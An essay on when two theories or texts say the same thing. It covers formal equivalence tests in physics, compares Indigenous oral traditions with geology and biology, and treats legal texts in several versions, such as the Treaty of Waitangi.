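The test of categorical equivalence uses the mathematical notion of a category, which has little to do with the categories of a conceptual scheme. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. For a theory, the objects are its models, and the arrows are structure-preserving maps between models. Two theories are categorically equivalent if some rule turns the models of one into models of the other. The rule must produce every model of the other theory, or an exact copy of it, and must match the arrows between any two models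 one for one with the arrows between their counterparts. For physical theories, supporters of the test also require the rule to preserve predictions.

Barrett and Halvorson prove that Morita equivalent theories are always categorically equivalent, and give a counterexample to the converse. We can picture it as two theories about a control panel with an endless row of switches, numbered from 0. According to the free theory, there is exactly one panel, and its switches can be in any positions. The restricted theory adds the condition that if switch 0 is on, every other switch is on too.

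A model of either theory is an infinite list of "on" and "off" settings. No structure-preserving map leads from one list to a different one, so the rule has no arrows between different models to match, and any one-to-one pairing of the models will do. Such a pairing exists because the restricted theory allows every arrangement of the other switches when switch 0 is off, which already gives it as many models as the free theory. It has one more model, with every switch on, but adding one model to infinitely many doesn't change how many there are.

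So the theories are categorically equivalent, although only one of them restricts the switches. But they are not Morita equivalent. In the restricted theory, the sentence "switch 0 is on" settles the position of every switch. No consistent sentence does this in the free theory, because a sentence has finite length and can mention only finitely many switches. The free theory therefore has no sentence that could translate "switch 0 is on".

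The pairing goes wrong because it doesn't take the models' internal structure into account. Laurenz Hudetz's *Definable categorical equivalence* (2018) proposes a test that does. Weatherall explains that under this proposal, one must be able to reconstruct each model from the model it is paired with, by something like an explicit definition.

March suggests also comparing the situations that each theory rules out. The restricted theory rules out a panel with switch 0 on and switch 1 off, and the free theory rules out no arrangement, so the match fails. March adds that one could read "switch 0 is on" as redundant notation that people may use only when all the other switches are on. The extra axioms would then be a convention about words, and there would be good reason to call the theories equivalent. This seems right, but it means someone has to interpret the theories before applying the improved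 test.

### Gravity with and without a force

The most discussed case from physics involves two versions of Newton's theory of gravity. In the standard version, masses produce a gravitational field, and the field makes bodies accelerate. The geometrized version has no such field. Instead, mass curves spacetime, and a falling body follows the straightest path available. This version resembles Einstein's theory but makes the same predictions as Newton's.

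Andrzej Trautman proved in 1965 that every model of the standard version corresponds to exactly one model of the geometrized version, with the same masses moving along the same paths. Under certain conditions, a geometrized model can also be converted back, but more than one standard model corresponds to it.

Suppose a stone accelerates towards the Earth at 9.8 metres per second squared, while the Earth hardly accelerates at all. Now suppose that a uniform field accelerates everything in the universe by a further 2 metres per second squared in the direction of the stone's fall. The stone then accelerates at 11.8 and the Earth at 2, so the gap between them closes exactly as before. These are two different situations in the standard version of Newtonian gravity, but the same situation in the geometrized version.

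Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent, because a definition would have to produce a single result in each direction. *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?* (Weatherall, 2014) examines how Glymour adapted definitional equivalence to physics. Weatherall objects that the same argument would make two formulations of electromagnetism different theories, even though physicists use them interchangeably. One formulation uses fields, and the other uses potentials, such as voltage. Adding ten volts everywhere leaves the fields unchanged, so many arrangements of potentials correspond to one arrangement of fields.

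They can do so because they take potentials that give the same fields to represent the same physical situation. Weatherall therefore relaxes the test so that translating a model into the other theory and back need only return a model that represents the same situation as the original. He concludes that the two theories of gravity are equivalent if standard models that differ only by a uniform field represent the same situation. If they don't, Glymour was right that the theories are not equivalent. In category theory, the choice is whether to include arrows between such models.

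Physicists have good reason to treat the two models as the same situation, because no experiment could detect a field that accelerated everything equally. Newton showed in the *Principia* that bodies move the same way relative to one another if a force accelerates them all equally in the same direction. But he also believed in absolute space, in which there is a fact about whether the Earth is accelerating. A physicist who treats the two models as the same has dropped that belief. So the geometrized version may match an improved version of Newton's theory rather than the one he held.

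### What form leaves out

Lawrence Sklar objected in 1982 that formal tests ignore what physical theories are about. "All lions have stripes" and "all tigers have stripes" have the same form, and replacing "lions" with "tigers" turns the first into the second. But they are about different animals, and only the second is true. In Weatherall's example from science, the same mathematics describes stock prices and a pollen grain drifting in water. Replacing "position" with "price" turns the theory of the grain into the theory of stock prices, but nobody would call them the same theory.

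Formal tests can count even contradictory theories as equivalent. Suppose there are three theories according to which there is exactly one boat. The boat is wooden in the first theory, not wooden in the second, and "blick", a made-up word, in the third. Defining "blick" as "wooden" makes the third theory definitionally equivalent to the first, and defining it as "not wooden" makes it definitionally equivalent to the second. *On Generalization of Definitional Equivalence to Languages with Non-Disjoint Signatures* (2018) shows that when theories may share words, the obvious form of definitional equivalence isn't transitive, so two theories can each be equivalent to a third but not to each other. It also shows that the smallest repair is to count theories as equivalent whenever they have translations that undo each other. By that standard the two contradictory theories are equivalent, because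 translating "wooden" as "not wooden" turns each into the other.

The usual reply is that nobody should apply a formal test on its own. According to *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (2019), both Quine and Glymour also required equivalent theories to have the same empirical consequences. This requirement distinguishes the theories about lions, pollen and boats, since anyone can tell those things apart by looking.

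Matching predictions don't settle the meanings of words for things that nobody observes. Quine imagined exchanging "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new text would contradict the old one, with sentences like "an electron of water contains two atoms of hydrogen", but if neither word occurs in reports of observations, the predictions stay the same. Quine thought the two texts expressed the same theory in different words. That is plausible if the new author uses "electron" for what everyone else calls a molecule, but if the author means electrons, the new text is false. The form and the predictions are the same either way, as with Quine's proxy functions, so something else has to determine which theory the text expresses.

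In *Saving the Noumena*, Sklar also considers a more extreme case, the theory that each of us is a brain in a vat whose experiences come from a machine. With a suitable structure, this theory could match our ordinary one in form and predict all the same experiences. Sklar thinks that if we count the two as equivalent, we have hardly gone beyond the positivists, who cared only about predictions. The formal match does not establish that the vat story is just a strange description of the ordinary world. Someone who accepts the equivalence on that ground is making a further, substantial claim about what the story means.

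In 2014 Kevin Coffey concluded that whether two theories are equivalent depends entirely on how people interpret them. On his view, they are equivalent when, so interpreted, they represent the world as being the same way. As Weatherall reports, Coffey thinks this explains why philosophers who agree about all the mathematics still disagree about gravity, and why they sometimes have to "fix" one of the theories before the two match. James Nguyen reached a similar view, that theories are equivalent when they license the same claims about the same systems. This is close to requiring that they have the same inferential role.

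Weatherall accepts much of this but does not think it makes the formal tests useless. It is often hard to tell what a physical theory implies about the world, and constructing the models and arrows forces people to say which differences they take to be real. People can also express the same interpretation in different ways, so Coffey still needs a way to tell when two interpretations agree.

A formal test can also rule out equivalence. If two theories make the same claims, it should be possible to translate between them without loss, so a proof that no such translation exists counts strongly against equivalence, whatever anyone intended. The two theories of the harbour fail this test, as do the two theories of the control panel. But the result depends on the standard of equivalence used. Definitional equivalence would count the geometries of points and lines as inequivalent, though most people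 would want to count them as equivalent.

This suggests that both form and interpretation have to match. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) defends this view on the ground that every physical theory has a formal part and an interpretation. A duality is a systematic match between theories that look very different. In string theory, for instance, a theory in which one dimension of space curls up into a circle of radius R matches a theory in which the radius is 1/R, in suitable units.

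*On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) argues that dual theories, as physicists interpret them, can make different claims about the world. For example, two such theories disagree about the size of a circle if "radius" means the same in both. Dean Rickles holds instead that dual theories describe a single structure and that the apparent conflict between them has no physical significance. This resembles the view that adding ten volts everywhere changes nothing. Both sides accept the same mathematical match between the theories, so they have to argue about whether the difference in size is real.

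Coffey's critics can also question the idea of interpretation. Dewar (2023), in *Interpretation and equivalence; or, equivalence and interpretation*, argues that many philosophers of science treat a theory like a foreign text, and think its equations get their meaning when we match them with a language we already understand. Dewar prefers to treat interpretation as working out the theory's internal structure of meaning. This fits the debate about gravity quite well, since that debate is about which differences between models should count as real. It helps less with the lions and tigers, because we can't tell from anything inside either theory which animal it is about.

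## Oral traditions and scientific accounts of the same events and species

Formal tests of equivalence require precisely stated theories, and few stories are that precise. A rougher method is to split the story and the scientific account into separate claims and compare those one at a time. For a disaster, the main claims are usually about what happened, where, when, why, and what people should do about it. Two accounts can agree on what happened and where but disagree on the rest, so there is often no good answer to whether they match as a whole.

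### The Cascadia earthquake, claim by claim

Geologists at first assumed that the Cascadia fault could not produce great earthquakes, because it had been quiet since Europeans settled the region. One reason they changed their minds was the "ghost forests" of dead cedars in the estuaries of Washington and Oregon. The cedars had grown above the tides until the land suddenly dropped and salt water reached their roots. Ludwin and colleagues explain that soil cores from the same estuaries show the land repeatedly rising slowly and then sinking abruptly. Radiocarbon dating placed the last drop about 300 years ago. According to Live Science's *Mystery of 18th-Century Tsunami Solved*, tree rings then narrowed the date to between August 1699 and May 1700.

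Japanese records made it possible to date the earthquake to the day. Several tsunamis had reached Japan without a local earthquake, and investigators had traced most of them to South America, where people kept records of earthquakes. LibreTexts' *A Japanese Tsunami from Cascadia* lists Peru in 1586 and 1687, and Chile in 1730 and 1751. Kenji Satake found one tsunami that matched no South American record. It arrived around midnight at the end of 27 January 1700, and a tsunami takes about ten hours to cross from Cascadia. So the fault broke at about 2 p.m. on 27 January in Japan, which was 9 p.m. on 26 January in Cascadia.

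This reasoning doesn't use the stories told on the North American coast, so it gives an independent date to compare them with. Ludwin and colleagues chose 40 stories from 32 sources, partly because they were clear and partly because they described effects typical of great earthquakes. Nine contained enough information to estimate a date. The estimates assume that a generation lasts between 15 and 40 years, that nobody remembers events from before the age of five or lives past 100, and that an "old" person is at least 40.

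Chief Louis Nookmis placed the events in his story four generations before his grandfather's father, who was born in about 1800. Four generations is 60 to 160 years, which gives a range of 1640 to 1740. Another informant said in 1936 that a masked dance had begun about 12 generations earlier. That is 180 to 480 years, which gives a range of 1456 to 1756.

The midpoints of the nine ranges average 1690. Without the earliest and latest midpoints, the average is 1701, which Ludwin and colleagues call remarkably consistent with the true date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ranges are between 100 and 315 years long, and averaging them makes sense only if all nine stories are about the same earthquake. Four mention only flooding, and Ludwin and colleagues accept that these could be about tsunamis from distant earthquakes. Two more date the origin of a mask that people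 associate with shaking, not an earthquake itself. The overlap between the ranges is better evidence, since all nine include the years 1690 to 1715, though ranges this long would often overlap anyway. The stories fit a great earthquake in 1700, but nobody could have found the year from them alone.

Hakai Magazine's *The Great Quake and the Great Drowning* describes how the scientists Thomas Heaton and Parke Snavely read a story of the Makah people, from the north-western tip of Washington, as a report of a real tsunami. They published the idea in 1985, two years before Brian Atwater reported the first evidence of sunken marshes. So at least one match was proposed before the geological evidence for it was reported, although Heaton already suspected the fault for other reasons.

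The table breaks three coastal accounts and the seismologists' account into separate claims. The Thunderbird and Whale account comes from the northern Olympic Peninsula in Washington. In the Yurok account, from northern California, Earthquake is a person.

| Claim | Nookmis's story | Thunderbird and Whale | Yurok account | Seismologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The land shakes at night and a big wave comes | The earth trembles and the waters roll up | The ground sinks and the sea pours in | A fault breaks, the coast drops and a tsunami follows |
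| Place | Pachena Bay | No exact place | The Yurok coast | The whole fault |
| Date | 1640 to 1740 | None | None | 26 January 1700 |
| Cause | None in the printed passage | A supernatural fight | Earthquake runs along the coast | One plate slips beneath another |
| Obligation | None in the printed passage | None | Dance to keep Earthquake away | None |

The accounts agree best about the event. Nookmis thought the shaking came at night, and the Japanese records imply the same. Archaeologists have found coastal villages that sank, flooded and lost their inhabitants at about the right time. PNSN's *1700 Cascadia Subduction Zone Earthquake*, a summary by the regional seismic network, says elders described shaking that left people unable to stand and went on until it made them seasick. Long shaking suggests a very large earthquake, because a long fault takes minutes to break.

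The stories of Thunderbird and Whale are harder to match with any one earthquake. In a Vancouver Island story, Thunderbird sinks his talons into Whale's back, and Whale dives and drags him to the bottom of the sea. The Olympic Peninsula version includes "a shaking, jumping up and trembling of the earth beneath", which sounds like an earthquake, but it also includes hail and lightning. Other stories connect the two beings with landslides and the debris left by glaciers. People on the coast were depicting Thunderbird and Whale long before the 1700 earthquake. Geologists have found signs of at least seven great earthquakes in the past 3,500 years, so the stories could be about any one of them, several of them, or earthquakes in general.

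Whether the story of a fight between Thunderbird and Whale contradicts plate tectonics depends on what the storyteller meant. Ludwin and colleagues think such figures were symbols that helped people remember and pass on information. If so, the story does not offer a rival explanation of the earthquake. A storyteller who meant that the fight caused the shaking would disagree with seismologists about the cause, but could still be right that the earth shook and the sea rose.

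The obligations in these stories are the clearest example of what a geologist's summary leaves out. In Hakai Magazine's retelling of the Yurok account, people climb a hill in headbands of woodpecker feathers to dance the earthquake away. In another of the nine datable stories, told in 1860, a flood explains how a man became chief, and the narrator adds that he was the great-grandfather of a chief then living. The point of that story was probably the chief's title, and Ludwin and colleagues used the genealogy behind the title to date the flood. Courts have had to judge similar claims about descent and territory.

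### Stories about a lost coastline

Cascadia is a favourable case because the earthquake was only two or three centuries old when people wrote the stories down. Many researchers think memories of particular events rarely survive more than 500 to 800 years of retelling. Nunn and Reid (2015), in *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast*, argue that stories from 21 places around Australia have lasted much longer. They think these stories describe the sea-level rise that followed the last ice age and ended about 7,000 years ago.

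In one story, an ancestor called Ngurunduri chases his two wives as they cross the strait from the South Australian mainland to Kangaroo Island, partly on foot. He makes the sea rise and drown them, and they turn into the small islands now called The Pages. Nunn and Reid calculate that people could have crossed if the sea had been 32 to 35 metres lower, and use a graph of past sea levels to find when it was last that low. The ages they give the 21 groups of stories range from about 7,250 to 13,070 years.

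This method dates a story by assuming that it describes something people saw, so it cannot show that they saw it. The stories contain no dates, and they differ from the geology about the speed of the event as well as its cause. In several of them the sea rushes in at once, whereas the real rise took thousands of years, although the sea may have flooded some flat or enclosed places quickly.

Henige (2014), in *Impossible to Disprove Yet Impossible to Believe*, rejects the claim that oral traditions preserve memories for thousands of years. He points out that missionaries in Australia usually began with Genesis, so Aboriginal people may have heard of Noah's flood before anyone recorded their own flood stories. He has a similar worry about a Klamath tradition in which the spirit Skell pulls a mountain down on top of the demon Llao. Franks, Nunn and McCallum (2024), in *The selective geography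 of volcanism in oral traditions*, take this story to be a memory of the volcanic collapse that formed Crater Lake in Oregon about 7,600 years ago. Henige argues that the story may have gone unrecorded for fifty or sixty years after Europeans arrived, and that several collections of Klamath myths omit it.

Nunn and Reid have a good answer to the suggestion that the Australian stories come from the story of Noah. Noah's flood recedes, but in the Australian stories the sea does not. They have more trouble with the suggestion that people invented the stories to explain the landscape. They admit that this has happened with meteorite craters, which some Aboriginal stories link to falling stars although the craters formed before anyone lived in Australia. They think it is less likely with a drowned coast, and they stress that stories from all around the continent agree. But anyone who sees a nearby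 island across shallow water might guess that it was once joined to the shore. Such islands are a common sight all around Australia, so invented stories could agree just as well as remembered ones.

Critics also complain more generally that researchers choose the match after they know the geology. Port Phillip Bay, next to Melbourne, shows how easily this can happen. Stories describe it as a dry hunting ground that the sea broke into. The bay was dry when the sea was lower, and it probably dried out again between 2,800 and 1,000 years ago, when sediment blocked its entrance. Nunn and Reid accept that most of the stories may recall the later event, but a match with either date would have counted as a success.

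Splitting stories into claims can make the problem worse, because it lets a researcher collect matching claims from different stories. Geologists have connected traditions of the Gugu Badhun people in Queensland with Kinrara, a volcano that erupted about 7,000 years ago. The matching details include fire along the watercourses and a choking dust. Colavito, in *Did Australian Aborigines Preserve a Memory of a Volcanic Eruption*, objects that the fire comes from one tradition and the dust from another, in which a witch-doctor digs a pit. Either story could be about the volcano, but the two together are weaker evidence than a single story containing both details.

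A story is more convincing when it contains two claims that researchers can date separately. Hamacher, Nunn and colleagues (2023) make this kind of argument about Tasmania in *The Archaeology of Orality*. Palawa elders described the rising sea cutting Tasmania off from the mainland. They also described a bright star near the south celestial pole, the point around which the southern stars seem to turn (University of Melbourne, *Tasmanian Aboriginal oral traditions among the oldest recorded narratives*). No bright star is there now, but the pole drifts over thousands of years, and one was much closer to it more than 10,000 years ago. Nobody could have guessed this from the coast or the modern sky. The argument still depends on identifying the star correctly and on how close to the pole counts as "near".

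### Why the cassowary is not a bird

In 1928 the zoologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of western New Guinea. He later wrote that the people there had 136 names for the 137 species he could distinguish, and that they confused only two dull-looking warblers. He took this as evidence that species are real divisions in nature that zoologists discover.

Nearly every name applied to exactly one species. This is stronger evidence than the totals alone, since 136 names could group the birds very differently from the 137 species. Such a close match is hard to explain unless any careful observer could find the differences between the birds. But the match is not always so close. When botanists compared plant names used by Tzeltal speakers in southern Mexico with scientific species, about three-fifths of the names corresponded to a single species, and most of the others covered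 several. Jared Diamond found that the Fore, also in New Guinea, named birds in great detail but had one word for all butterflies.

People can also agree about species but disagree about larger groups. Ralph Bulmer asked in 1967 why the cassowary, a large flightless bird, is not a bird to the Kalam of the New Guinea highlands. The Kalam word *yakt* covers flying birds and bats, while cassowaries belong to a separate category, *kobtiy*, partly because they have no proper wings and their feathers look like hair. Bulmer thought this didn't fully explain the separation, because the Kalam also treated cassowaries rather like kin. Hunters had to kill them without drawing blood and keep away from growing taro afterwards.

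If we translate *yakt* as "bird", the Kalam seem to be wrong about cassowaries and bats, but zoologists would agree with them about both if we translate it as "flying animal with a backbone". The second translation is better. Like the translation that makes the Ptolemaic astronomers' claim that the Sun is a planet true, it keeps the word's reference but loses some of its inferential role. For example, a zoologist who learns that an animal is not a *yakt* can't infer anything about how to hunt it.

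Ludwig, in *Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge*, explains such cases by pointing out that properties in nature tend to come in clusters. An animal with a cassowary's feet will also have a cassowary's call, eggs and diet. People who study the same animals will notice many of the same clusters, whatever their reasons for looking, so their ontologies overlap. The overlap is only partial because the properties they care about depend on their goals and on the part of the world they deal with.

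On this view, zoologists and the Kalam can agree completely about which animals are cassowaries and still group them differently without either being wrong, because zoologists are interested in ancestry and the Kalam in flight, hunting and gardens. The account also implies that people should agree less where nature has no clear clusters. Without this implication it would be empty, since it would only attribute any agreement to clusters and any disagreement to goals after the fact. The classification of stones seems to support the implication. Fleeman Garcia (2026), in *Beyond Geomythology*, reports that Southeast Asian "thunderstones" include stone and bronze axes, fossils, ceramic jars and natural glass. No scientific kind comes close to matching that category.

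Ludwig and El-Hani (2020) say in *Philosophy of Ethnobiology* that combining local and scientific knowledge raises questions about values and politics as well as about what exists. A conservation agency and a village might agree on which fish live in a river and still disagree about who may catch them.

### Twins that are birds

The Kalam statement about cassowaries makes sense once we know what *yakt* covers, but other statements remain puzzling even when every word seems to have a good translation. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported in 1956 that the Nuer, who live in what is now South Sudan, say that twins are birds. He insisted that they meant more than that twins are like birds.

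Evans-Pritchard explained the Nuer saying that twins are birds by the relation both have to God, or Spirit, which the Nuer associate with the sky. Birds belong to the sky because they fly, and twins belong to it because the Nuer see a double birth as a special act of Spirit. The Nuer did not mean that twins have beaks or feathers. The shared relation to Spirit explains why twins avoided eating birds and eggs, and why, when an infant twin died, the family said that it had flown away and laid the body in a tree.

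The Nuer often name twins after guinea fowl and francolins. These birds live mostly on the ground, so the names are odd for people of the sky. Claude Lévi-Strauss argued in 1962 that the saying compares the position of twins, who stand between ordinary people and Spirit, to that of ground birds, which stand between other birds and the earth. His account explains the names better than Evans-Pritchard's, but it is harder to believe that ordinary speakers had so abstract a comparison in mind.

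Dan Sperber's work on apparently irrational beliefs suggests that the Nuer who said twins are birds may have had no definite interpretation in mind. People can accept a sentence as true because their elders say it, without having worked out exactly what it means, as many Christians do with the doctrine of the Trinity. If the Nuer did this, different speakers should give different answers when asked what else follows from twins being birds.

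Martin Holbraad and some other anthropologists think all such explanations start from the wrong question, namely why the Nuer would say something that seems false to us. They think the saying may instead show that we don't yet know what the Nuer mean by "twin", "bird" or "are". This is a reasonable concern about "are", but it is less plausible about "twin" and "bird", because the Nuer apply those words to the same children and animals as everyone else does.

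The component method helps a little here if we apply it to what the saying commits people to. The saying supports conclusions about food, burial and Spirit, but none about wings or eggs. A good translation has to preserve that pattern, so it cannot treat the saying as bad zoology or as a casual comparison. The method does not decide between Evans-Pritchard and Lévi-Strauss, who agree about most of the pattern.

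Eduardo Viveiros de Castro argued in 2004 that translators should worry more about words that seem to match. His main example comes from the Amazon, where many people hold that jaguars see themselves as human and see blood as manioc beer. A jaguar and a person would both say "beer" but refer to different liquids. He found a similar problem with *txai*, a word for a brother-in-law or male cross-cousin that Brazilians have taken to mean something like "brother". Brothers are alike because they have the same parents, while brothers-in-law are connected by a difference, since one man's sister is the other man's wife. Both words can express friendship towards a stranger, but they suggest different ideas of friendship.

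Viveiros de Castro called his method controlled equivocation. The translator assumes that matching words conceal a difference and tries to keep it visible rather than look for a synonym that would hide it. This is nearly the reverse of charity and has the opposite weakness, since always presuming a difference can lead the translator to find disagreement that isn't there. The presumption is useful for *yakt* and *txai*, but there is no obvious reason to apply it to "big wave".

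### Objections to science as the standard

Some Indigenous scholars object to checking traditions against science at all. Cutcha Risling Baldy, who is Hupa, Yurok and Karuk, uses the term "colonial parallelism" for treating Indigenous ideas as interchangeable with Western ones. Fleeman Garcia applies the criticism to people who look for geology in myths, arguing that the experiences they present as universal are always ones that Western science already recognizes. Reading Thunderbird and Whale as a symbol for a tsunami fits this description fairly well.

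Fleeman Garcia also complains that writers on geological myths choose what to study according to whether it agrees with science. Chinese medicine uses "dragon bones", which palaeontologists identify as the remains of extinct mammals, and these writers praise this as an early insight. They ignore cinnabar, a red mineral that Europeans long took for a mixture of dragon's and elephant's blood. Yet both substances mattered to physicians partly because people thought they came from animals.

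The list of event, place, date, cause and obligation is open to the same objection. Dates matter to a seismologist, but Chris Ballard found that traditions in Papua and Vanuatu are more about who came first and which chief is senior. A comparison that has a row for dates and none for seniority will make those traditions look vague. Adding the row is easy, but an outsider may not know that it is missing. Ludwig argues for "ontological self-determination", roughly a community's right to decide which categories it uses to describe its own world.

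Other Indigenous scholars have welcomed scientific support. Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux writer, was deeply critical of archaeology but accepted the Crater Lake story as an eyewitness account. The Palawa historian Greg Lehman, a co-author of the Tasmanian work, regards scientific validation as reinforcement and stresses that researchers should work with Indigenous scholars. In *Marine transgression and the creation of Yorke Peninsula/Guuranda, South Australia* (Roberts, Mollenmans and Rigney 2019), Narungga and non-Narungga authors work together in this way to consider the Narungga sea-level stories.

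The objection is strongest against treating a scientific match as the measure of a tradition's worth. A story can establish a chief's title or teach people how to behave near a dangerous lake whether or not a geologist can date it. The objection is weaker against using science to check a particular claim. If someone says that the sea once covered a village, salt-water sand in the ruins is evidence for it, no matter who finds the sand. People can also check a tradition's claims scientifically while valuing the rest of it. The new translation that dated Nookmis's story was part of a project run by the Huu-ay-aht First Nation itself, which covered the recordings in full, not just the part about the wave.

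## Legal texts and legal categories in more than one tradition

Deciding what a legal description covers can make someone lose money or land, whereas nobody's rights change when a geologist decides that a story and a layer of sand record the same wave. Two legal texts can therefore describe the same thing and still have different legal effects, for instance if only one obliges an official to act. Courts also have the authority to choose one reading and enforce it, even when a translator with the same evidence would be undecided.

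A tomato is a fruit in botany, but the US Supreme Court classified it as a vegetable for tariff purposes in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). *It's a Vegetable, Goddamn It!* (2006) explains that the Tariff Act of 1883 taxed imported vegetables but not fruit. Importers named Nix sued the collector of the port of New York to recover duty they had paid under protest. The Court agreed that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine, as cucumbers and peas are. But witnesses had testified that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in trade, so the Court used the words' ordinary meaning. Because people ate tomatoes with the main part of dinner and not as dessert, the Court counted them as vegetables, and the importers lost.

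The botanist and the customs officer are describing the same tomatoes without contradicting each other, because one uses "fruit" for a part of a plant and the other for a kind of food. Their statements also differ in inferential role, since only the customs officer's supports a demand for money. If the witnesses had said that traders counted tomatoes as fruit, the Court might well have agreed, even though the tomatoes would have been the same. Legal categories can also vary with the purpose of the law. Under a 2001 European Union directive on jam, tomatoes and carrots count as fruit.

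### One treaty, two texts

The Treaty of Waitangi is a much harder case, because it has two texts and it partly concerned who had the power to make law. Māori chiefs, or rangatira, began signing it with the British Crown in February 1840. According to Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*, Britain's representative, William Hobson, and his secretary, James Freeman, wrote the first draft in English. The missionary Henry Williams and his son translated it into Māori overnight. More than 500 rangatira signed, all but 39 of them on copies in Māori.

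The table compares the English text with Hugh Kawharu's modern translation of the Māori text. Kawharu aimed to show how Māori would have understood it. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Translation of the te reo Māori text* reproduces his translation with notes.

| Subject | English text | Māori text, as Kawharu translates it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | The chiefs cede sovereignty | The chiefs give the Queen "complete government" (*kawanatanga*) over their land |
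| What Māori keep | Undisturbed possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property | The "unqualified exercise" of their chieftainship (*tino rangatiratanga*) over lands, villages and treasures |
| Land sales | Only the Crown may buy | The chiefs will sell land to the Queen at an agreed price |
| Citizenship | The rights of British subjects | The same rights and duties as the people of England |

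*Kawanatanga* comes from *kawana*, a Māori form of "governor". The Waitangi Tribunal's *Meaning of the treaty* explains that Māori knew the word from the New Testament, where it described Pontius Pilate, and from the Governor of New South Wales. It adds that "sovereignty" had no direct equivalent in Māori society. Still, Williams could have used *kingitanga* or *mana*, the words for sovereign power in the declaration of independence that northern chiefs had signed in 1835. If he had asked the chiefs to give up their *mana*, they would have understood much better what Britain wanted.

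*Tino rangatiratanga* is the full authority of a chief. It covers more than ownership, because a chief also had authority over people, and Kawharu notes that the "treasures" include such things as ancestral lore and sacred places. So the English text grants more to the Crown and the Māori text guarantees more to the chiefs, and neither contains the other. No one could carry out both in full unless "sovereignty" meant something weaker than the power to make law for everyone.

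A 1975 law requires the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission of inquiry into Māori claims against the Crown, to decide issues raised by the differences between the texts. The Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) concludes that the rangatira who signed in the north that February did not cede their authority to make and enforce law over their people or territories. It explains that they agreed to a governor who would control British subjects and keep the peace. The governor and the rangatira would be equals with different spheres of influence, and would negotiate case by case where the two populations mixed.

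The Tribunal relied heavily on what people said at the time. The rangatira (chiefs) heard the Māori text and Hobson's explanations at Waitangi on 5 February, and asked for assurances that the Governor would not be above them. Britain intended to acquire sovereignty but did not explain this clearly. The Tribunal held that the agreement consisted of what the rangatira assented to, and that Britain, which had drafted and explained the treaty, was responsible for making its intentions clear.

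One difficulty for this conclusion is that even in Kawharu's translation, the chiefs give the Queen complete government over their land, which sounds like more than authority over settlers. Pilate was also a governor, and he could have people executed. Kawharu answers that the signatories could not have understood government to mean sovereignty. That seems too strong, since chiefs who asked whether the Governor would be above them had evidently thought of the possibility. The Tribunal gives a better answer, that the chiefs raised the possibility and signed after receiving assurances against it.

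The historian Ned Fletcher argued in *The English Text of the Treaty of Waitangi* (2022) that the British officials who drafted the treaty used "sovereignty" for a power mainly over settlers, which left Māori to govern themselves. If he is right, the two texts come much closer to meaning the same thing, and later readers created much of the conflict by giving "sovereignty" a stronger meaning. But his argument concerns what the drafters meant, so it would not show that Hobson explained that meaning well.

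The NZ Herald reports that the Tribunal's conclusion reversed statements in its earlier reports that Māori had ceded sovereignty. The newspaper also reports that Christopher Finlayson, the minister responsible for Treaty negotiations, replied in 2014 that there was "no question that the Crown has sovereignty in New Zealand". His statement doesn't contradict the Tribunal's conclusion, which was about an agreement made in 1840. The Tribunal expressly left open how the Crown came to have the sovereignty it exercises today.

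### When every version counts as the original

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the general rule for interpreting treaties in several languages. Each text that the parties have made authentic has equal authority, unless the parties agreed that one should prevail. An interpreter presumes that the terms mean the same in every authentic text. If comparing the texts reveals a difference that the ordinary methods of interpretation don't remove, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles them, given the treaty's object and purpose.

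The International Court of Justice used this rule in the *LaGrand* case of 2001. Two years earlier it had ordered the United States to try to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while it considered Germany's complaint. Arizona executed him anyway, and the Court had to decide whether such orders were binding. In the English text of its statute, the Court may "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", which could be only advice, but the French text has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The Court reasoned that the statute's purpose was to let it settle disputes, and that it couldn't do so if a party was free to destroy the rights in dispute first. It therefore held that its orders were binding.

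The presumption of shared meaning is a little like the principle of charity, because the interpreter assumes agreement before looking for differences. It is reasonable when lawyers on both sides have checked both texts, but much less reasonable for the Treaty of Waitangi, since most signatories could not check the English. The Convention doesn't apply to treaties made before it came into force, but an interpreter who borrowed its rule would still have to decide what the treaty's purpose was, and the two preambles emphasize different purposes. The Tribunal's reasoning is closer to the rule the US Supreme Court used in *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), which was to read treaties with Native American nations as those nations would naturally have understood them.

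The European Union has 24 official languages, and every version of its legislation is equally authentic. In *CILFIT* (1982), its Court of Justice held that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions. The Court also warned that a legal term doesn't necessarily mean the same in EU law as in the law of a member state. When versions differ, the Court looks to the purpose and general scheme of the rules.

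In 1969 the European Commission let member states sell cheap butter to people on welfare. The German and Dutch versions of its decision required buyers to present a coupon with their name on it, but the French and Italian versions required only an "individualized" coupon. Erich Stauder, a German recipient, objected to revealing his name to shopkeepers. The European Court of Justice chose the less demanding requirement because it was enough to achieve the decision's purpose, so a coupon could identify its owner by some means other than a name.

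This approach gives everyone the same law, but people can't always rely on the version they can read. In the *Lubella* case of 1996, the German text of a regulation on cherry imports referred to sweet cherries, while the other versions referred to sour ones. The Court held that the regulation covered sour cherries in Germany too. It made sense to treat the German word as a mistake because all the versions were supposed to express one rule, whereas two legal traditions that developed separately have no such common rule.

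### What changes when a law names both texts

New Zealand's Parliament often avoided choosing between the two texts by referring in statutes to "the principles of the Treaty". In 1987 its Court of Appeal held that the differences between the texts did not matter for the case before it, and that the principles required the Crown and Māori to treat each other as partners, reasonably and in good faith. Relying on the principles let judges decide cases without settling who had ceded what, though it left them considerable freedom to say what the principles were.

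On 23 February 2026 the Cabinet decided to change many of these references. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of legislation including reference to the principles of the Treaty* explains that no statute covered by the review would set a standard higher than "take into account". An official who now has to "give effect to" the principles would only have to consider them, and could then decide against them. Both wordings would refer to the same principles, but Māori could demand much less under the new one.

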